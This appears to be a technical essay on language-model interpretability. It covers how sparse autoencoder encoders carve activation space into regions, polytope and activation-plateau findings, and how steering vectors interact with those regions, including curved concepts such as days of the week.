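If K is 1 and each bias equals −½‖wᵢ‖², the TopK encoder picks the latent whose encoder vector is nearest to the activation. The resulting regions are the prototype cells in Gärdenfors's theory of concepts. An encoder made of weighted sums can thus sort activations by location, provided each latent has its own bias.

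The decoder affects only how well the SAE rebuilds the activations within each of these cells, not the cells themselves. Budd and colleagues also derive the most accurate autoencoder that can use a different linear map plus a constant in each cell. It rebuilds an activation from its cell's mean plus the few directions along which that cell's activations vary most, much as Shafran and colleagues describe a cluster. An SAE is less accurate because its cells share one set of decoder vectors. The benefit of sharing them is that a given latent adds the same vector wherever it is active.

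### Each encoder assumes a shape for concepts

For a latent to be active for only one concept, its region must contain that concept's activations and exclude all others. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that choosing an encoder means assuming something about the shape of concepts.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts that one latent can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a halfspace | those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
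| TopK without separate biases | a union of cones with a common tip | those that differ from the rest in angle |
| SpaDE | a union of polytopes near a prototype | those that differ from the rest in location |

The entry for TopK depends on the analysed version having no separate biases. With separate biases, a TopK encoder can also separate concepts by location, according to the theorem by Budd and colleagues.

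Hindupur and colleagues designed the SpaDE encoder to avoid assuming that boundaries are flat. Each latent has a prototype p, and its score is −λ‖x − p‖², so the nearest prototype has the highest score. A function called sparsemax then subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. The amount is set so that the final strengths add up to one. For example, suppose the prototypes are at 0, 2 and 5 on a line and λ is 1. At x = 0.9 the scores are −0.81, −1.21 and −16.81. Sparsemax subtracts −1.51 from each, which gives strengths of 0.70 and 0.30 for the two nearby latents and 0 for the distant one.

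A SpaDE latent whose prototype is surrounded by other prototypes is active only in a bounded region. But the latents' strengths must add up to one everywhere, so every point, however remote, has at least one active latent. The latents with the outermost prototypes therefore have unbounded regions.

To test their argument, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters in the plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any halfspace that contains its centre also contains the centre of at least one outer cluster. They trained SAEs with 128 latents and used the F1 score to measure how well the best latents picked out each cluster. The F1 score combines the share of a latent's active points that belong to the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that activate it, and a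 perfect latent scores 1.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of up to 1 on outer clusters but never more than 0.5 on inner ones. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both, while TopK did somewhat poorly on both. The shape of the regions doesn't fully explain the low ReLU scores. For an inner cluster at (1, 0), the halfspace 1.7x₁ + x₂ > 0.9 contains nearly all of it and only one other cluster, which gives an F1 score of about 0.67. Training evidently didn't find this halfspace.

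A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, K, for every activation, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied. The other encoders could use more latents for clusters that varied in more dimensions.

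These artificial clusters suit SpaDE because they are round and differ in location. The plane also makes flat boundaries look worse than they would in a language model. In five or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any one of six points in general position from the others, and residual streams have hundreds of dimensions or more. Results from trained networks are more informative. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, and SpaDE had a latent with a perfect F1 score for each part of speech they tested, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. If anything, the comparison favoured the other encoders, because the team reported those encoders' best results over many settings but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE latents matched a few of ten image classes perfectly, including tench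 (a fish) and French horns. None of these tests used concepts that can occur together, such as anger and French in the same sentence.

### Separating a concept with several latents

The region where several latents are all active may isolate a concept that no single latent does. In the six-cluster example, the halfspace 1.7x₁ + x₂ > 0.9 contains the inner cluster at (1, 0) and the outer cluster above it. Its mirror image, 1.7x₁ − x₂ > 0.9, contains the same inner cluster and the outer cluster below it. If one ReLU latent is active in each halfspace, both are active for the inner cluster and for almost nothing else in the data.

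Zhang and colleagues state the general conditions. They define a concept as a set C of examples, with D as the set of all other data points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it (in the plane, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points). For a finite set of examples, their two theorems come down to this:

- One ReLU latent can separate C from D exactly when the convex hulls of C and D don't overlap.
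- Several ReLU latents can do so together exactly when no point of D lies in the convex hull of C.

The inner cluster fails the first condition because it lies within the hull of the outer clusters, but it meets the second because no other cluster lies within its own hull. If a point of D lies in the hull of C, requiring more latents to be active can't exclude that point while keeping all of C. The region where several ReLU latents are all active is an intersection of halfspaces, so it is convex, and any convex region that contains C also contains C's hull. For example, if several ReLU latents are all active on a whole circle of activations, they are also all active on the points inside it.

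These theorems concern whether suitable latents could exist, but training may not produce them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight clusters in the plane, one of them surrounded by others. For the surrounded cluster, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, and requiring seven latents to be active together raised it to 0.887. With a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These figures come from the best of ten training runs. In the same ReLU SAE, an outlying cluster that one halfspace could isolate scored 0.475 with one latent and 0.996 with three. A concept may therefore need several latents because of where the boundaries ended up after training, rather than because of its shape.

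The gains on real data were mixed. Five ReLU latents together raised the F1 score for images of tench from 0.446 to 0.768, but three latents raised the score for sentences from one-star reviews only slightly, from 0.541 to 0.590. A single TopK latent had the best overall score in 12 of the 15 image and review categories. A TopK latent can be selective on its own because competition with other latents already limits its region.

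In a language model, the regions often only approximated a human concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Its region roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. For "b", the region also included tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so the latent seemed to mark a "b" near the start of a token. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st" instead. The TopK latents for letters usually had positive scores on the tokens they missed, but other latents scored higher.

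Latents that separate the data points may still fit the concept poorly elsewhere in the space. The two halfspaces around the inner cluster overlap in a wedge that extends infinitely to the right, so both latents are active even at (100, 0), 99 units from the cluster's centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish separation, which concerns only the data, from approximation, which requires the region to fit the concept throughout the space. ReLU latents can approximate any convex concept as closely as we like, but the number needed may grow quickly with dimension. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, the error bound with m latents is proportional to m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven.

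### When does adding a vector activate a latent?

Adding αv to an activation changes a latent's score from w·x + b to

w·x + b + α w·v.

If w·v is positive, adding αv activates a ReLU latent once α exceeds −(w·x + b)/(w·v). In the first example, w·v is 1.24 and an activation at (−3, 0) has a score of −4, so any α above about 3.2 activates the latent. The required α depends on the starting point, but one large enough α works for any bounded set of starting points, because v lies in the interior of the halfspace's recession cone. The same holds for JumpReLU with b − θ in place of b. If w·v is zero, adding v has no effect on the latent, and if w·v is negative, adding v moves the activation away from the region.

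Steering with an SAE usually means adding a latent's decoder vector, so it matters whether that latent's w and v point in broadly the same direction. Liu and Deng (2026) found in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the two are highly aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2 models. Adding enough of the decoder vector should therefore activate most of these latents.

Adding αv also affects the other latents. At large α, every ReLU latent whose encoder vector has a positive product with v is on, and every latent with a negative product is off. If the signs were evenly split, about half of the latents would be active. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, that would be about 33,000, when normally only a few dozen are active. The target latent would be on, but the full set of active latents would look nothing like that of a natural activation.

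Raising a TopK latent's score may not keep it on, because its score must also be among the K highest. As α grows, the starting scores matter less, and the latents with the K largest values of w·v end up with the highest scores. Suppose K is 1 and two latents on a line have scores x + 5 and 2x. Moving right from x = 0 raises the first latent's score, but the second overtakes it at x = 5 and the first switches off. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, as an activation moves right from −2, latent 1 is on at first, off between −1 and 1, and on again after that. If, for every direction v, at least K other latents have a larger w·v, the latent's region is bounded and a strong enough push in any direction turns it off.

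*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent in a TopK SAE can learn a decoder vector that points in the right direction for a feature but an encoder vector that almost never gets the latent into the top K.

### Combinations of latents

Now suppose we want several particular ReLU latents to be active at once, and that there are no more of them than dimensions. If none of their encoder vectors is a weighted sum of the others, we can find a vector u that satisfies

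w₁·u = 1, w₂·u = 1, and so on for each latent.

Adding αu raises the score of each of these features by α, so a large enough α activates them all from any starting point. If one of the encoder vectors is a weighted sum of the others, some nonzero u is perpendicular to all the encoder vectors. Adding any multiple of u then leaves the scores unchanged, so any point where the features are all active lies on an infinite line of such points. In both cases the region is unbounded, unless it is empty.

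In practice, there are nearly always fewer active latents than dimensions. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 16 to 64 active latents, and the model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. A list of the latents active on a typical activation therefore never describes a bounded region.

Requiring other latents to be inactive can make an unbounded region bounded. Suppose three ReLU latents in the plane have the scores x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. The first two are both active in the quarter-plane where x₁ and x₂ are positive, which is unbounded. If the third must be inactive, x₁ + x₂ can be at most 1, which leaves a bounded triangle.

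Most regions can be bounded when the state of every latent is specified. A standard formula gives the number of regions that flat boundaries in general position create in a space. For 65,536 boundaries in 2,304 dimensions, it implies that about 93% of the regions are bounded. The formula doesn't give the regions' sizes or identify which of them contain activations, and it doesn't apply if all the boundaries pass through a common point.

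Whether additive steering can reach an SAE's regions therefore depends on how much of the latent pattern we want to set. Adding a fixed vector can switch on one ReLU latent, or a few dozen with independent encoder vectors, for every input, but it may be unable to reproduce the full combination of active and inactive latents found in natural examples of the concept.

### Activating a latent and producing its concept

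The calculations so far concern the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, whereas steering adds the decoder vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) steers with decoder vectors because it describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. Knowing when a latent is active may tell us little about its decoder vector, and vice versa. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and uncorrelated activations, or perpendicular decoder vectors and perfectly correlated activations, even when the SAE rebuilds every model activation exactly.

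One reason for the difference is the large offset that a language model's activations share. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that encoder vectors are almost perpendicular to this offset, and argues that their directions therefore can't reliably line up with meaning. Decoder vectors lined up somewhat better, and latents with more similar decoder vectors tended to have more similar explanations (rank correlation 0.42).

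*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". A latent in a later layer promoted the word "hair", although the tokens that activated it most were not forms of that word. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly reflected the input, and those in the last third mostly affected the output. Few did both. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful.

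Liu and Deng found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing latents' vectors with the model's vectors for individual words. In the early layers, many encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input words, but almost no decoder vectors matched a coherent group of output words. By the final layer, more than half of the decoder vectors matched a coherent group of output words, and hardly any encoder vectors still matched input words.

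Even a latent that affects the output may not affect it consistently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active latent from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. The changes rarely shared one direction. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as the country a city is in, usually had effects along several directions. Latents involved in copying had even more scattered effects, which makes sense because a latent that helps the model copy a word should promote a different word in each context. These experiments removed active latents, so they don't directly measure what happens when we add a decoder vector where the latent was off.

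The SAE defines these boundaries, but the language model runs without the SAE. When steering moves an activation across a latent's boundary, the later layers receive only the changed activation, and their output may be much the same on either side.

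## Does the network itself treat activation space as regions?

A network's own ReLU units also create boundaries in activation space, and unlike an SAE's boundaries, these affect what the network computes. But even an untrained ReLU network has them, so the boundaries alone don't show that the network sorts its activations by meaning. To find out whether it does, some researchers have examined the regions between the boundaries, and others have moved activations and recorded where the output changes.

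### Polytopes and spline codes

Suppose a layer in the plane has the ReLU units

h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1),

and passes on y = h₁ + 2h₂. The boundaries x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 divide the plane into four polytopes, and y has a different formula in each.

| Units that are on | Spline code | y |
|---|---|---|
| both | 11 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| h₁ only | 10 | x₁ |
| h₂ only | 01 | 2x₂ − 2 |
| neither | 00 | 0 |

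Each formula is an affine map. The spline code has one digit per unit, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so it identifies the polytope and shows which units contribute to the output there.

Units in later layers add boundaries that bend. For example, a unit that computes max(0, y − 3) switches on where y exceeds 3. Its boundary runs up the line x₁ = 3 to the point (3, 1), slopes to (0, 2.5), then continues left along x₂ = 2.5. It bends where it meets the earlier boundaries because the formula for y changes there. The new unit adds a third digit to each code, and the whole network is still one affine map within each resulting polytope.

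Two polytopes that share a face have codes that differ in one digit, so their affine maps differ only by one unit's contribution. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* therefore uses the number of differing digits, called the Hamming distance, to estimate how differently a network transforms two activations. The estimate is rough because a single unit with large weights can matter more than many others. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so its polytopes have blurred edges and their codes are approximate.

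### Three predictions from 2022

Black and colleagues derived three predictions from this picture and tested them on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and partly on GPT-2-small. They started from polysemantic neurons and directions, which respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responded to both dog noses and metal poles. They predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several monosemantic regions, each with a single meaning.

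To find such regions, they clustered the activations and found that most clusters were monosemantic. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular types of animal, and GPT-2-small had clusters for strings of DNA and for specific emotional states. Clustering the spline codes also worked. One cluster of codes in GPT-2-small grouped "http" with "https", and another, in a later layer, grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. A code records only whether each unit is on, but it still confines the activation to one polytope, so it retains much of the information about location.

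These clusters are weak evidence that polytopes specifically matter. Networks compute roughly smooth functions, so any small enough region should contain activations that the network transforms similarly. Black and colleagues expected other clustering methods to work too, and a reader of their post noted that similar inputs could be expected to have similar activations. The evidence would be stronger if activations projected onto a single polysemantic direction formed separate clusters, each with its own meaning.

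Although Black and colleagues wanted to show the limits of directions, they also looked for meaningful ones. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the activations as sums of non-negative multiples of a few vectors, to extract 64 vectors from one layer of GPT-2-small. Most of these directions appeared to keep a single meaning, whereas a strong version of the polytope view suggests that their meaning might change from one polytope to another. The same method found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1, so some features in both networks seem to be directional.

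The same reader objected that the directional view never required networks to be linear. On that view, a layer takes in meaningful directions and applies its nonlinearity, and researchers then read new meaningful directions from the result. Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, operates on polytopes, so the polytope view has to explain something that the directions after each layer don't. The objection seems right, and it makes the other two predictions more informative, because they concern where training puts the boundaries.

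Black and colleagues predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured density by dividing the Hamming distance between two activations' codes by the ordinary distance between the activations, because activations for different classes are further apart and would have more boundaries between them anyway. In the trained network, density was lower within classes. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance (t = −14.7), and it grew toward the output. An untrained network didn't show this difference, so training does place boundaries slightly more densely between classes.

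Multiplying an activation by a growing number keeps its direction the same but eventually changes the classifier's answer, for example from cougar to cheetah. Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was that these changes would occur where boundaries are dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation and the origin, which was missing in untrained networks. But the class also changed far from the origin, where there were few boundaries. They concluded that polytopes mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

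The network's answer can change without the activation crossing a polytope boundary. Within a polytope, the network applies one formula, and each class's score changes at a constant rate as the activation grows. If the scores are 10 + α and 2α, the second class overtakes the first at α = 10, although no unit has switched on or off.

### Activation plateaus

A more direct approach is to ignore the individual units and measure how the output changes as an activation moves. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran ten-token passages through GPT-2-small. They took the last token's activation after the first layer and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the new next-token probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical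 and grows as they become more different.

For real activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They repeated the test from artificial starting points drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the divergence rose immediately. They call the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

Some of the flatness may come from using KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change when changes are small. A curve would therefore start out flat even if the network had no plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same step-like shape when activations were altered just before the output, where no layers remained to create a plateau. When the paper measured the distance between late-layer activations instead,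 the curve sloped steadily upward before the jump, so the output does change on a plateau, though slowly. There is stronger evidence for the contrast between real and artificial starting points, because it also appeared with the distance measure.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used the distance measure in larger models, from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts with last-token activations A and B after the first layer, replaced A with

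A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and recorded how far the final-layer activation moved. In one pair, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output changed little at first, jumped, and then changed little again. For pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

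Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, so models learn the stable regions. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

It is less clear that the regions correspond to meanings. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the pairs with the gentlest curves all ended in the same token, even when the passages were otherwise unrelated, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly its own token, so many of these boundaries may separate tokens rather than meanings. The "mist" and "dust" example suggests that similar tokens can share a region, but it was one of only three similar pairs that the team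 wrote by hand.

Stable regions are much larger than polytopes. Along a path from one prompt to another, Janiak and colleagues usually saw one jump in the output, while hundreds or thousands of units switched sign. They also say that polytopes, unlike stable regions, don't correspond to differences in meaning. This is plausible for single polytopes, since a typical path crosses so many without much effect. It is also compatible with the finding that polytope boundaries are slightly denser between classes. In GPT-2 Large, the density of sign changes also rises at the edge of a plateau, so the edge may be where many polytope boundaries lie close together.

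### How layers build a plateau

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to the feedforward layers. These layers process each token separately and contain the ReLU or GELU units, while attention layers move information between tokens. In GPT-2 Large, holding the feedforward outputs constant along the path from A to B removes the plateaus completely, but holding the attention outputs constant makes little difference. The plateaus are also almost unchanged in a version of the model retrained to work without rescaling its activations.

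Plateaus become flatter, and their edges sharper, as the activation passes through more layers. To see how this can happen, suppose that each layer takes a point that is a fraction t of the way from A to B and moves it to the fraction

3t² − 2t³.

After three such layers, a point that started at 0.3 is at 0.04, and one that started at 0.6 is at 0.80. Each layer moves points only moderately, but the effects compound. Near the midpoint, each layer multiplies distances by 1.5, so ten layers multiply them by about 58. Real layers are more complicated, but in GPT-2 Large the feedforward layers are likewise most sensitive to their input near the edge of a plateau.

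Plateaus therefore also depend on the layer at which one intervenes, because an earlier change passes through more layers that can shrink or amplify it.

### Do plateaus show that features are regions?

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory that assumes features are directions. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. A network that computes with such features needs to suppress these small disturbances, a process researchers call error correction. Under this theory, a real activation contains perhaps 100 active features out of some 20,000. A random change adds a little to many inactive features, but each addition is too small to pass a threshold, so the output stays nearly the same.

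Another reader replied that even a network with fewer features than dimensions should have plateaus. If the network gives correct answers, its output should be stable around real activations, because correct answers rarely depend on tiny variations in the input. If it also reads information along certain directions, random changes have little effect on any one reading. GPT-2-small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random step of length 50, the typical distance between two activations, changes the component along a given direction by only about 50/√768 ≈ 1.8. The reply explains why a good model would have plateaus, but not how its layers produce them, so some kind of error correction is still possible.

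Both explanations use directional features and predict plateaus. If a later unit switches on when w·x exceeds a threshold, the output is flat on one side and changes at the boundary. The region on the far side is a halfspace, which additive steering can reach. A plateau between two activations therefore doesn't show that either lies in a bounded region.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that an activation left its plateau sooner when they moved it toward another real activation than toward a random point, which suggested that the network was more sensitive to real features. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from x toward a target y means adding a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. To avoid this, they replaced y − x with the difference between two other activations in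 a test on about two million tokens at layer 6. Real differences then had almost the same effect as differences between random points with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

The better baseline also resolved much of a puzzle about SAEs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to disturb GPT-2's output far more than a random change of the same size. The difference was smaller when the random changes had realistic covariance, although the results varied between layers.

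### Evidence that feature directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an activation had to rotate toward each of two candidate feature directions, such as wealth and gender, before later activations changed by a set amount. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two. If the network responds especially to individual features, an even mixture should need a larger rotation than either feature alone. This test doesn't depend on one direction being more sensitive than another.

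They model the response as a function of

w₁|a|ᵖ + w₂|b|ᵖ,

where a and b are the components of the change along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and p is an exponent fitted to the data. Suppose we scale both directions so that a push of length 1 along either one ends the plateau. An even mixture of length r has components r/√2, so it ends the plateau when r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). If p is 2, this is 1, and the mixture is just as effective as a single feature. If p is very large, it approaches √2, and the plateau becomes a square whose sides are independent thresholds.

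An exponent above 2 can produce the required error correction, but p = 2 can't. With p = 2, the response is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions, so it can't make a larger number of feature directions all more sensitive than their mixtures.

The researchers altered activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the response near the end of the network. The table gives the mean exponents for several kinds of direction, including two unlabelled kinds of candidate feature and three kinds of control.

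| Direction | Mean exponent |
|---|---|
| Difference of means between contrasting prompts | 2.42 |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 |
| Vectors optimised to change later activations | 2.21 |
| Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variance) | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The exponent for contrasting prompts was also above 2 in five other models, and it fell toward 2 as the team rotated the directions away from the original features. The control that used randomly paired activations is the most informative because it involves the same kind of subtraction as the contrasting prompts, but the pairs have no concept in common.

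The effect is real but modest. At the median exponent for contrasting prompts, 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5% longer than a single feature to end the plateau. Because their candidate directions are imperfect, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true features would have higher exponents. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponents were 3 to 3.4, and they fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned. The same misalignment could explain the values in language models, but this network is too different from them to confirm this.

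Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may not come from error correction. The layers may have learned a general robustness, or they may return activations to a curved surface on which natural activations lie. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

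These results are consistent with a combination of the two views. Near a given activation, the network seems to respond to particular directions, each with something like a threshold, and together the thresholds enclose the plateau. An activation can therefore lie in a region whose edges are defined by features that are directions.

### Natural activations and artificial ones

If directions fully described activation space, adding up suitable feature vectors should produce an activation with a plateau of its own. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2-small. They took the latents active in a real activation, replaced each with a different latent at the same strength, and decoded the result. Their most careful version also roughly matched real activations in how often the main latent is active and how closely the other latents' decoder vectors align with it.

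These artificial activations behaved much like real ones when used as targets. The team moved real activations toward each kind of target in steps of 0.5 and recorded where the output changed fastest. On average, this happened after 41 steps toward real activations, 43 toward the artificial ones, and 52 toward random points. But when the team started from the artificial activations, the plateaus were much less pronounced than those of real activations and looked similar to those of random points. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

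Real activations thus have some structure that a sum of similar latents lacks. Perhaps only certain combinations of latents occur in real activations, and the method didn't match these. The experiments covered one early layer of one small model, so they don't rule out that some sum of latents would have a plateau.

Finlayson and colleagues found a similar contrast in three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around circles centred on the origin, passed every point through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved. Where it moves slowly, the layers are pushing nearby points together. Where it moves quickly, they are pulling points apart. On a circle through two natural activations, each activation sat in a slow stretch, or basin, with a fast barrier between them. Pairs drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance usually shared a single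 basin. The height of the barrier alone distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair.)

This is better evidence for regions than a plateau around one point, because the layers keep natural activations apart but not artificial ones with similar overall statistics. Finlayson and colleagues also found that artificial activations at first shrank in many layers while natural ones grew, and that this difference faded over later layers. They interpret the change as gradual error correction, but it might also arise because each layer adds its own output to the artificial activation, diluting it.

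However, every point on these circles is equally far from the origin, so the experiments locate basins by angle and don't show whether or where they end as an activation grows longer. A basin could be a narrow cone that extends outward forever, which is a reasonable guess because later layers rescale their inputs. In that case, adding a strong enough fixed vector that points well inside the cone could move every activation into the basin.

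### What happens when steering crosses a boundary?

Plateaus suggest that later layers may absorb a weak steering vector, while a slightly stronger one may suddenly change the output. This is an inference for most steering methods, because the plateau experiments mainly used random directions or movements toward unrelated activations. Finlayson and colleagues tested it more directly by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. With the preceding text removed, the activations lay in two basins along the steering direction. The model's most likely next token was generally English in one basin and Chinese in the other.

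They then used the basins to choose the steering strength separately for each activation. This adaptive method moved each activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The vector was always the difference between the mean English and mean Chinese activations at layer 16. The table shows the most likely next tokens for 10,000 steered positions in each of two sets of English text. Tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation, make up the rest.

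| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original difference of means | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, by basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each activation | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on both sets, and by a wider margin on text unlike the Wikipedia articles used for tuning. This supports the view that basins matter for steering. But a single tuned strength did nearly as well, so one vector can evidently move most English activations into the Chinese region. On Wikipedia text, the best possible strengths did far better than the adaptive method, so the slowest point of a basin is often not the best target.

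In an older Llama model, Finlayson and colleagues also moved the activation at the first position of a reply into what they identified as a refusal basin. The model then refused to explain why the sky is blue, and its later activations mostly lay in the same basin without further steering. Changing one activation was enough to produce a refusal in this example, but the later activations may have been in the basin only because the reply had already begun as a refusal.

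Results from ordinary steering fit the idea of absorption less well. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), automated graders scored how strongly replies expressed a chosen trait at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose even at small strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell. Coherence dropped sharply as the strength increased. If the later layers had absorbed weak steering, both trait expression and coherence should have stayed flat at first.

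These findings may be compatible. Even a strength of 1 may have been enough to leave the plateau. Steering vectors also aren't random, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that contrasting-prompt directions changed later activations more than random directions did, even at small angles. Averaging over prompts can also hide sudden changes. If four prompts switch abruptly at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the share that has switched rises steadily from 25% to 100%.

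An abrupt change doesn't prove the activation has crossed into another region either. In the simplified model Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, every token's score changes at a constant rate, yet the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Converting scores into probabilities is enough to produce this shape. For example, if there are only two tokens and steering raises the difference between their scores from −5 to 0 to 5, the first token's probability goes from 0.7% to 50% to 99.3%. Measuring the activations in later layers avoids this problem, because it shows whether the layers themselves respond abruptly.

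A vector that has no visible effect at low strength may still represent the concept, particularly if it is added in an early layer, because many later layers can then dampen its effect. Increasing the strength in small steps and measuring the output for each prompt, as well as the average, would show whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

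## What must steering do when a concept lies on a curve?

Tuning the strength of a steering vector only helps if the vector points the right way. When a concept's values lie on a curve, the direction from one value to the next changes along the curve. A vector that works from one starting point can therefore fail from another, no matter how strongly it is applied.

### Moving around the week

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and the later days following anticlockwise. To two decimal places, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Both steps move forward one day, but they point in nearly opposite directions.

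If we add the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday, we get (−1.28, 1.22). This point is 1.76 from the centre, well outside the circle, and the nearest day is still Thursday. Shrinking it back onto the circle puts it slightly on the Wednesday side of Thursday instead of at Friday, so returning an activation to the curve doesn't guarantee that it is in the right place.

Averaging the steps over all seven starting days doesn't work either, because the steps form a closed loop and add up to zero. If we compute a difference of means for "one day later" from examples that cover every day equally, the steering vector has length zero.

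A rotation does work for every day. It moves (x₁, x₂) to

(0.62x₁ − 0.78x₂, 0.78x₁ + 0.62x₂),

which takes Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday. We can still describe this as adding a vector, but the vector now depends on the activation we start from.

A straight path between two distant days passes far inside the circle. The path from Monday to Thursday has the right endpoints, but its midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), is only 0.22 from the centre, which puts it inside the circle by 78% of the radius. For neighbouring days, the midpoint is inside by only 10%.

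Leaving the circle matters only if the later layers respond badly to it. Suppose they score each day by 10 times the dot product of the activation and that day's position, then convert the scores to probabilities. An activation at Tuesday gives Tuesday a probability of 96%. The point on the chord from Monday to Thursday that lies in Tuesday's direction gives it 52%, which still makes it the most likely day. Moving along the chord therefore takes the output through the days in the right order, but with less confidence.

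The result is worse if the days also differ in other dimensions. In the extreme case, where all seven positions are perpendicular to one another, the chord from Monday to Thursday comes no closer to Tuesday than to Saturday. The output would then switch from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday or Wednesday.

### Curves in Llama, and how SAEs divide them

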